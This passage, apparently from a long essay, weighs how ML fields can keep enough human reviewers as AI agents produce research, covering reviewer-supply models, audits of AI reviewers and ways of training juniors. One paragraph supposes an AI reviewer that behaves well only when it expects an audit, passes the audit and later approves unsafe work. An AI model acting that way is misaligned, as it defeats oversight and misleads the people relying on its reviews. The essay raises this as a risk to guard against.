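ML researchers can rarely reduce a claim to a statement like this. Rerunning the code for the leaky gesture model would produce 99% again, because the fault is in the code. A program can confirm that the code produced the reported number, but it can't prove that the volunteers resemble the people who will use the system, or that the researchers tuned the rival method fairly. It could check that no volunteer appears in both the training and test data, but somebody has to think to request it.

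Tests of automated reviewers show a similar pattern. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe systems that caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation. ML is still easier to check than much of biology, since a team can often repeat an experiment on another set of chips. Hall notes that scientists have to make a protein in a laboratory and try it in a living system to test its predicted function.

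Even with proof checkers, mathematicians may struggle to keep up with AI-produced proofs. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and DeBardeleben notes that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### A simple model of reviewer supply

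No one seems to have counted how many people can review ML research well, so the numbers in this model are invented. They illustrate how a shortage could develop and aren't a forecast.

reviewers next year = reviewers this year × (1 − exit rate) + juniors who finish training

Suppose a field has 1,000 expert reviewers, 5% of them leave each year, and training takes five years. At first, 50 juniors finish each year and replace the 50 reviewers who leave. Then every group stops taking new juniors. Those already in training keep finishing for five years, so the field still has 1,000 reviewers and anyone counting them would see no change. After that, the number falls by 5% a year. Ten years later it is:

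1,000 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 599

A complete stop is unlikely, since the employment data show that hiring has slowed but not stopped. If groups halved their intake instead, the field would have about 800 reviewers at the same point.

Longer training delays the decline but makes it harder to reverse. The last column below assumes that groups react two years after the number starts to fall by going back to taking 50 juniors a year.

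| Length of training | Years before the number falls | Reviewers after 15 years with no new trainees | Lowest number if groups resume training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 513 | 857 |
| 5 years | 5 | 599 | 735 |
| 8 years | 8 | 698 | 630 |

Recovery is slow because an intake of 50 closes only 5% of the remaining gap each year. Getting halfway back to 1,000 would take about 14 years, unless groups trained more juniors than before.

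Demand could matter even more than supply. Suppose the 1,000 reviewers can just keep up today, and the amount of research to review grows by 10% a year. After 15 years there is about 4.2 times as much:

| Growth in demand | Share reviewed after 15 years, normal training | Share reviewed after 15 years, no new trainees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 10% a year | 24% | 14% |
| 20% a year | 6% | 4% |

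If demand for reviewing grew 10% a year, the field would have to add 15% of its current number of reviewers every year, three times the usual intake. Demand could grow much faster, since Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents took only a few weeks to produce work that would take months to review. Training more juniors would help, but it wouldn't be enough on its own for people to review everything.

The model also does not account for reviewers' skill. Experienced people may get worse at spotting faults if they stop running experiments, or get faster at it with AI help. They may also dislike the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that many researchers want a career checking what machines produce. If 8% left each year instead of 5%, and 50 juniors still finished in each of the first five years, only about 380 reviewers would remain after 15 years.

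### Whether AI can take over reviewing in time

In the main example, the number of reviewers starts to fall only after five years. AI has improved so quickly that it may review research reliably before then, in which case the shortage might never matter.

There is some evidence for this. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their collection before a person had looked at it. In one case, the agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Agents later found in an audit that the checker had accepted invalid steps, and after repairs and a new run the total was 203. Human reviewers don't set a very high standard. In controlled trials, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had put into manuscripts.

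But the count of known errors favours the agents, because it leaves out any error they missed that no person has found yet. AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. They also cite human reviewers who found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review. Many of these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of what AI reviewers will miss in five years.

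Gusev and Bernal Neira propose to settle the question by audit. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models changed. If experts find no errors in a sample of n claims, a standard rule gives:

highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the error rate is below 1%, experts would have to check about 300 claims and find nothing wrong. At three days each, that is 900 working days, or about four years of one person's time, though a single claim may take less time to check than a whole paper. To find out whether AI can replace expert reviewers, the field would need those reviewers to do a separate audit for each kind of claim and each major new model.

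In alignment research, the AI reviewers may also be misaligned. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, points out this problem with handing review to other agents. An AI reviewer that behaved well only when it expected an audit could pass the audit and still approve unsafe work later.

Groups also have to decide how many juniors to train without knowing how good AI review will become. If they keep training juniors and AI takes over reviewing in three years, they will have paid to train some people they don't need as reviewers. But the field could be short of reviewers for more than a decade if groups stop training them and AI review remains unreliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly warn that a field can't quickly restart its training once it has stopped. This risk is a good reason to keep training some juniors, but not necessarily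 as many as before.

### Learning to review by reviewing

Juniors could also learn to review AI-produced research by reviewing a lot of it. Agents can supply as many papers, logs and results as juniors could read. This practice would maintain the supply of reviewers even if juniors stopped running experiments, unless they need hands-on work to develop judgment.

Bainbridge's account suggests that practice alone won't be enough, because people also need to find out whether they were right. A junior who approves a flawed paper may never hear about the flaw. In trials, training improved peer reviewers' results only slightly, which is also a little discouraging, but the trials don't show what several years of reviewing with good feedback would do.

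As agents improve, juniors will also see fewer faults. At three days per paper, a full-time reviewer finishes about 75 papers a year. If 2% of them contain a serious fault, the reviewer gets one or two faulty papers a year and may miss the faults. Someone who debugs their own experiments is likely to encounter more faults than that in a month.

Trainers could put known faults into papers and reveal them after each review, which would give new reviewers examples and feedback. Bainbridge recommended simulators for a similar reason, but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. She therefore thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults.

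There seems to be no direct evidence on whether this would produce expert reviewers of ML research. The six-month trial of junior researchers described earlier could help test it by adding a group that only reviewed papers with planted faults. The important test would use kinds of fault that none of the groups had seen. If the reviewing group found as many of these faults as the group that ran its own experiments, hands-on research would matter less for training reviewers than Bainbridge's argument implies.

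### Managing with fewer experts

A field may not need 1,000 reviewers if people check only a sample of its results. A sample of 300 claims gives about the same precision whether agents have produced 10,000 claims or a million. The number of reviewers needed would then depend on how many kinds of claim and how many new models there were, and much less on total output. AI could also help each reviewer check more claims. If it doubled the number each could check, 600 reviewers would do the work of 1,200 today.

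Gusev and Bernal Neira describe teams at software companies in which people review only the code changes they consider risky and leave the rest to tests and agents. They suggest that research fields do something similar by deciding which kinds of result need a person's judgment, and revising that decision when audits justify it.

Random sampling can estimate a typical error rate well, but it will probably miss a rare, dangerous flaw. If one result among 100,000 contains such a flaw, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. In safety research, a company might rely on that one result to release a model it should have kept back. Experts would have to identify the high-stakes results and check them all, and identifying them also takes judgment.

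Someone also has to answer for decisions based on the research. DeBardeleben argues that institutions can't hold today's AI agents accountable the way they hold people accountable. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that a responsible person who can't check a claim can only sign off on it. There must therefore be some minimum number of human experts, including at least one who understands each specialism.

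Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to invest in more people. They think experts will have to audit results, notice errors that many models share, and choose the direction of research. They admit that agents may take over these roles and that they can't yet say what the extra people would do. Their recommendation is therefore a judgment about risk rather than a finding.

A field could test whether it can manage with fewer experts by having some experts fully review a random sample of the results it classed as low-risk. If they found serious flaws, the field would need a better way of sorting results or more reviewers. If they found almost none over several generations of models, it could safely let the number of reviewers for that kind of result fall.

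## Ways of training that keep the practice

Even if people check only a sample of AI-produced research, some juniors have to become good enough to do the checking. Teachers and lab heads have proposed several ways to give them the practice this takes. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from the experiments on programmers and students, and some proposals are supported only by argument.

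### Learning a skill before using AI for it

Krishnan (2026), in *Build expertise first*, proposes that doctoral students learn each skill unaided and only then use AI for it. Krishnan, who helps run PhD training at the University of Colorado Anschutz, thinks AI differs from earlier tools such as calculators, statistical software and search engines, which carry out a procedure a person has chosen. Generative AI can also choose the procedure, interpret the result and write it up, so a student can finish an analysis without doing the thinking it was meant to teach. The student also can't properly check the analysis, because checking takes expertise they haven't yet developed. Krishnan calls this the verification paradox.

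Students are ready to use AI for a task once they can do it alone, explain their reasoning and catch errors. A companion guide, Krishnan's *Expertise before augmentation* (2026), covers data analysis, literature reviews, writing, figures and talks.

*You need to make AI guidelines for your lab* (Blekhman, 2026) illustrates the paradox with a trainee who asks AI which microbes differ in abundance between groups of samples. The code runs and the figures look professional. But such data usually give only each microbe's share of a sample, so when one microbe multiplies, the shares of the others fall even if their numbers haven't changed. A trainee who doesn't know this won't think to ask whether the analysis accounted for it.

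For the gesture model, Krishnan's sequence might have the junior write the data split and the scoring code by hand, then explain to a supervisor why frames from one volunteer must stay together, and then find the fault in a split that someone else wrote. After that, an agent can write the splits. By then the junior has practised planning and verification, which an agent would otherwise take over.

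Krishnan argues for the sequence from how expertise develops but doesn't test it, and some of the earlier experiments fit it badly. Children who used Codex from their first Python lessons did no worse on later tests. The chess button harmed stronger players as much as beginners, so skill may not protect a person who stops practising. A lab that adopts the sequence should probably retest people occasionally. The paradox is also a little overstated, since a junior who couldn't write a good split might still notice the same shirt in both the training and test frames.

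### Rules in labs and courses

Some labs have turned this idea into rules. JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees*, which the biomedical lab compiled with the help of a language model, draws on the rules of Krishnan's lab. RILab's *AI expectations*, from a lab at the University of California, Davis, sets different rules for different levels of experience. One of its tables is stricter than JRaviLab's list in some places and looser in others:

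| Use of AI | JRaviLab | RILab, one experience level |
|---|---|---|
| Help with syntax | For languages the trainee already understands | Never for basic syntax |
| Writing code | After 5 to 10 unaided attempts at that kind of task | Never for functions or whole pipelines |
| Finding errors | After the trainee has located the problem area | Case by case |
| Explanations | After an independent attempt | Always, for code |

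RILab's ban on syntax help seems to preserve the least valuable kind of practice, the kind that slowed down people working without AI in the last Trio pilot. Blekhman's rule is more useful for research. Under it, a trainee who understands a statistical method may ask AI how to write it in a new software package, but shouldn't ask AI to choose the method.

JRaviLab's count is easy to follow but arbitrary, because one junior may master a task in three attempts and another in fifteen. Krishnan's threshold measures the right thing, but testing it takes a supervisor's time.

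The practice also takes a lot of the junior's time. Suppose a junior needs four days to code and debug an experiment by hand, and half a day with an agent. Five unaided attempts would take 17.5 extra working days, and ten would take 35. A doctoral student can spread that time over several years. A fellow with ten weeks, or 50 working days, would spend 40 of them on ten unaided attempts and have only ten left for a project. A short fellowship could instead choose one skill, such as evaluating a model, and have the fellow practice only that skill unaided.

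In courses, instructors can check more systematically that students have the foundations before letting them use AI. Duke Kunshan University (2026) describes redesigning several courses this way, including one on the principles of machine learning.

Other rules mainly require openness. Rivera's *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) requires mathematics students at Purdue to disclose whether and how they use AI. A psychology graduate programme at the University of Maryland (2026) has students and supervisors discuss AI use before a project begins and requires students to disclose AI-written text and code. If students are candid, such rules give supervisors a chance to notice when a student has stopped practising.

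Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-generated writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% of that year's dissertations contained any disclosure of AI use. At most, then, about one in six dissertations with AI writing disclosed it. Graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were also less likely than others from the same programme and year to enter academic research. They may have learned less, or students who already planned to leave academic research may have put less effort into the writing.

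None of these rules comes from an alignment training programme or an ML fellowship, where there may be too little time to follow them.

### Trying first, and tools that hold back the answer

A less demanding rule lets juniors use AI from the start, provided they attempt each problem first. Kennedy Albar's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *For students, ‘try first’ is good advice in the age of AI* (2026), argues that students go wrong by turning to AI too soon. A junior with a failed training run might spend ten minutes writing down the most likely cause and the quickest way to check it, then ask the assistant. For five such problems a week, this takes less than an hour.

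The evidence suggests that juniors need to make a real attempt at a problem before turning to AI. In the Berlin economics trial, requiring students to read alone before using the AI tutor didn't help them, and many saved up their questions until they could use it. Requiring a written diagnosis makes the attempt harder to skip than requiring a wait does, and the junior can compare the diagnosis with the AI's answer.

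Coding agents make this rule harder to follow, because an agent may fix a fault before the junior knows there is one. Before each run, the junior could write down the range of scores they expect and tell the agent to stop without fixing anything if the result falls outside it. In the gesture example, a junior who had predicted 75 to 85% would see the 99% and have a chance to question it.

Some commercial tools have a setting that holds back part of the answer. OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It provides guiding questions and hints before a solution. Anthropic added a learning mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, the following month. The agent writes most of the program but leaves short pieces for the user where there is a real choice to make. Study Mode mainly gives the user practice in generating solutions, while Claude Code's mode gives practice in making a few of the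 decisions in a project that the agent otherwise carries out. Both add some time, but far less than working without AI would.

The closest randomized evidence comes from the Turkish high school, where a tutor that gave hints removed most of the harm of an ordinary assistant but did not clearly improve exam scores. *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*, by An, Baumer and colleagues, describes an "emerging consensus" among educators that AI hinders novices when it provides answers but not when it helps them refine their understanding. The trials support this view less firmly than "consensus" suggests, since students in the Middlebury experiment learned more with an assistant that would write their whole essay.

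Tools can also ask users about what they want built. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor for developers who write instructions for a code-generating model. The tutor generates code from each instruction but never shows it to the developer. It looks for what would go wrong in the code and asks about that. If the code would fail on an empty list, for example, the tutor asks what the function should do with one.

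Fifteen professional developers used the tutor for an hour. The average score of their instructions rose from 63.0 before the session to 71.7 afterwards, when they worked on new tasks without the tutor. They improved most at stating constraints and saying how to handle errors. But the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from an hour's practice. The model that coached the developers also graded them on the same eight criteria, and the scores measure the instructions rather than the resulting code. The method is still interesting for research training, because asking "what should happen if the two classes look alike?" makes a junior think about failures before an agent runs anything.

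Juniors can turn all of these settings off, and the chess students' growing use of the button suggests that many would. A supervisor who wants juniors to use a learning mode probably has to make it the default.

### Reproducing results and finding planted errors

Agents can now reimplement a published paper in hours, but juniors who do it by hand still get practice in debugging. Unlike in new research, they know roughly what score to expect, so they can tell when something is missing.

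No trial seems to have tested this on ML researchers, though it fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation that people learn by resolving errors. The junior goes a week or more without a new result, but a group can lose less time by choosing a method it needs as a baseline anyway. The junior can also write only the training method and evaluation by hand and leave the data loading to an agent. They can then compare the finished code with an agent's version, and if the scores differ, finding the fault gives them more practice.

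Reviewing experiments with planted errors keeps juniors practised at verifying results. The junior judges each result and writes down the evidence for that judgment before learning the answer. Developments Today reports a proposed framework for medical training whose second stage is similar. Learners first show that they can reason without AI, then practise testing its answers against clinical evidence, and only then use it with patients under supervision.

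Agents can easily produce faulty experiments, but an expert has to confirm that each fault changes the result and that the experiments meant to be sound have no faults. If checking and discussing each experiment takes an hour, a set of 20 takes half of the expert's working week. Several groups could share one set and divide the work, as long as the answers don't leak.

Juniors will also look harder for faults than they would in ordinary work when they know that half the experiments contain them. A trainer could avoid this by occasionally planting a fault in the group's real projects without warning. The trainer would have to record every planted fault and remove it before anyone relied on the result, since a forgotten one could end up in a paper.

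### Testing understanding instead of counting papers

These exercises take time away from producing papers, so juniors are unlikely to do them if employers count papers. Output is also a poorer guide to skill when an agent writes the code.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying another approach for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also reports that ICLR, a major ML conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

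STOC limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, make their papers public and submit a video explaining the work. They and the reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how they use it. Even with the five-paper limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without it.

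The video is the part that tests understanding. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain why the problem matters, how the proof works and what made it difficult. At least one author has to present it on camera. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the worry that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers.

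Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. For a conference the size of ICLR, it would take 25,000 hours. The test also shows only that one author can explain the paper, and a junior co-author may understand none of it. Because the talk is recorded, the speaker doesn't have to answer follow-up questions.

Hiring committees can ask those questions. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would then test how thoroughly the candidate understands these works, for example in a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

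The limit has precedents. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts points out that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few attached papers, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three. Under a three-paper limit, candidates gain nothing directly from a fourth.

They can still gain from having more to choose from. Suppose one junior writes three papers and another has agents produce twelve, and each paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between the worst and the best in the field. The first junior's papers will be at the 50th percentile on average. The second junior's best three will average:

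(10 + 11 + 12) ÷ 3 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.85, or the 85th percentile

The interview therefore matters more than the limit. A committee interviewing an ML candidate could choose one of the three papers and ask what would happen if part of the method were removed, whether the baseline was fair, and which number the candidate trusts least. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct such interviews but expects computer science departments to feel uneasy about it.

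### Why juniors and groups may not choose to practise

A junior with a deadline in six weeks might finish two papers by delegating everything to AI, or one while learning to evaluate models properly. The second paper goes on the junior's CV immediately, while the skill may not show for years. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that even the most capable people may rationally skip the learning, because promotion depends heavily on early output. One research group's *AI Usage Policy* (2026) notes that people who give an agent a research task and walk away can publish more papers, but it assumes rather than shows that they learn less.

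Research groups have a similar problem, since a group that pays to train someone may lose them to a competitor. Teaching also slows research down more than it used to. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who try out rough ideas on an AI and get an answer in minutes, where a student might have taken a week or a month. Students used to learn how to formulate a problem by working through such ideas. A supervisor who still gives one to a student is now choosing to teach, even though the research will go more slowly.

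Some supervisors will make that choice. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) tells senior academics that they have a duty of care to their students and their field. But an appeal to duty doesn't change the resources that groups need to provide training.

### The case for funding training as a shared asset

If many organisations benefit from a trained researcher and only one pays, the field will train too few researchers. Suppose training a junior to be an expert reviewer costs a group $100,000 more than the junior's work is worth during that time, and the reviewer's later work is worth $250,000 to the field. The group expects to receive 30% of that, or $75,000, before the reviewer moves on. It would lose $25,000, so it doesn't train the junior, even though the field as a whole would gain $150,000. An outside funder could change the decision by paying the group a little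 over $25,000. These figures are invented, but a group has the same reason not to train someone whenever its share of the benefit is smaller than its cost.

Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) argues for public policy on the grounds that the productivity gains from AI come from people who built their expertise before the tools existed, and that waiting until those people are gone would make repair much more expensive. It also says that governments would have to help develop AI that teaches rather than substitutes for learning. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, similarly recommends that universities and funding agencies prioritize training and funding students and early-career researchers. Mathematicians have an interest in more funding for mathematics, but their argument could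 still be right.

Nobody knows how many human reviewers ML will need in ten years, so it is unclear from this argument how much training to fund. AI companies also benefit from trained researchers, so they could pay part of the cost. Funded students can delegate their work to AI as easily as other students can. To reward groups for training juniors as well as for taking them on, a funder could base part of each group's payment on how well its juniors do on a test without AI.

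### Whether the old skills are still worth practising

All of this practice could be wasted if juniors won't need the skills. Mehra and colleagues write that many long-standing software skills are becoming obsolete, and that developers now need to state their intentions and constraints clearly to AI. A junior who spends 35 days coding experiments by hand could have spent them learning to direct agents, which is closer to the job they will have.

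People on both sides of this argument use the calculator as an example. Duke Kunshan's report compares its rule to learning multiplication by hand before using a calculator. But hardly anyone now learns to work out square roots by hand, and few people seem worse off for it. Krishnan considers the comparison misleading because a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can make that decision too. This is a good reason to practise making those decisions, but a weaker one for practising typing the code that carries them out.

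People usually defend practice by saying that it can build worthwhile understanding, even if nobody needs the skill itself. Krishnamurthi (2026), who has programmed for 40 years and enjoys using coding agents, says in *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* that long manual work gave experienced people a sense of what can go wrong, and that people without this sense won't know when an AI has failed them. Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, tells doctoral students in AI that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as before, because the limit is the human brain. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether juniors should spend those hours writing code or studying experiments that agents have run.

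The reply is most convincing when the work exposes juniors to the faults they will later have to recognise. Building a data split by hand probably does this, unlike memorising the commands of a plotting library. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that institutions change over years while models improve over months, so a curriculum designed around today's models will be out of date by the time it starts. A training programme could therefore check each year which exercises make juniors better at catching errors in the newest agents' work, and drop the rest.
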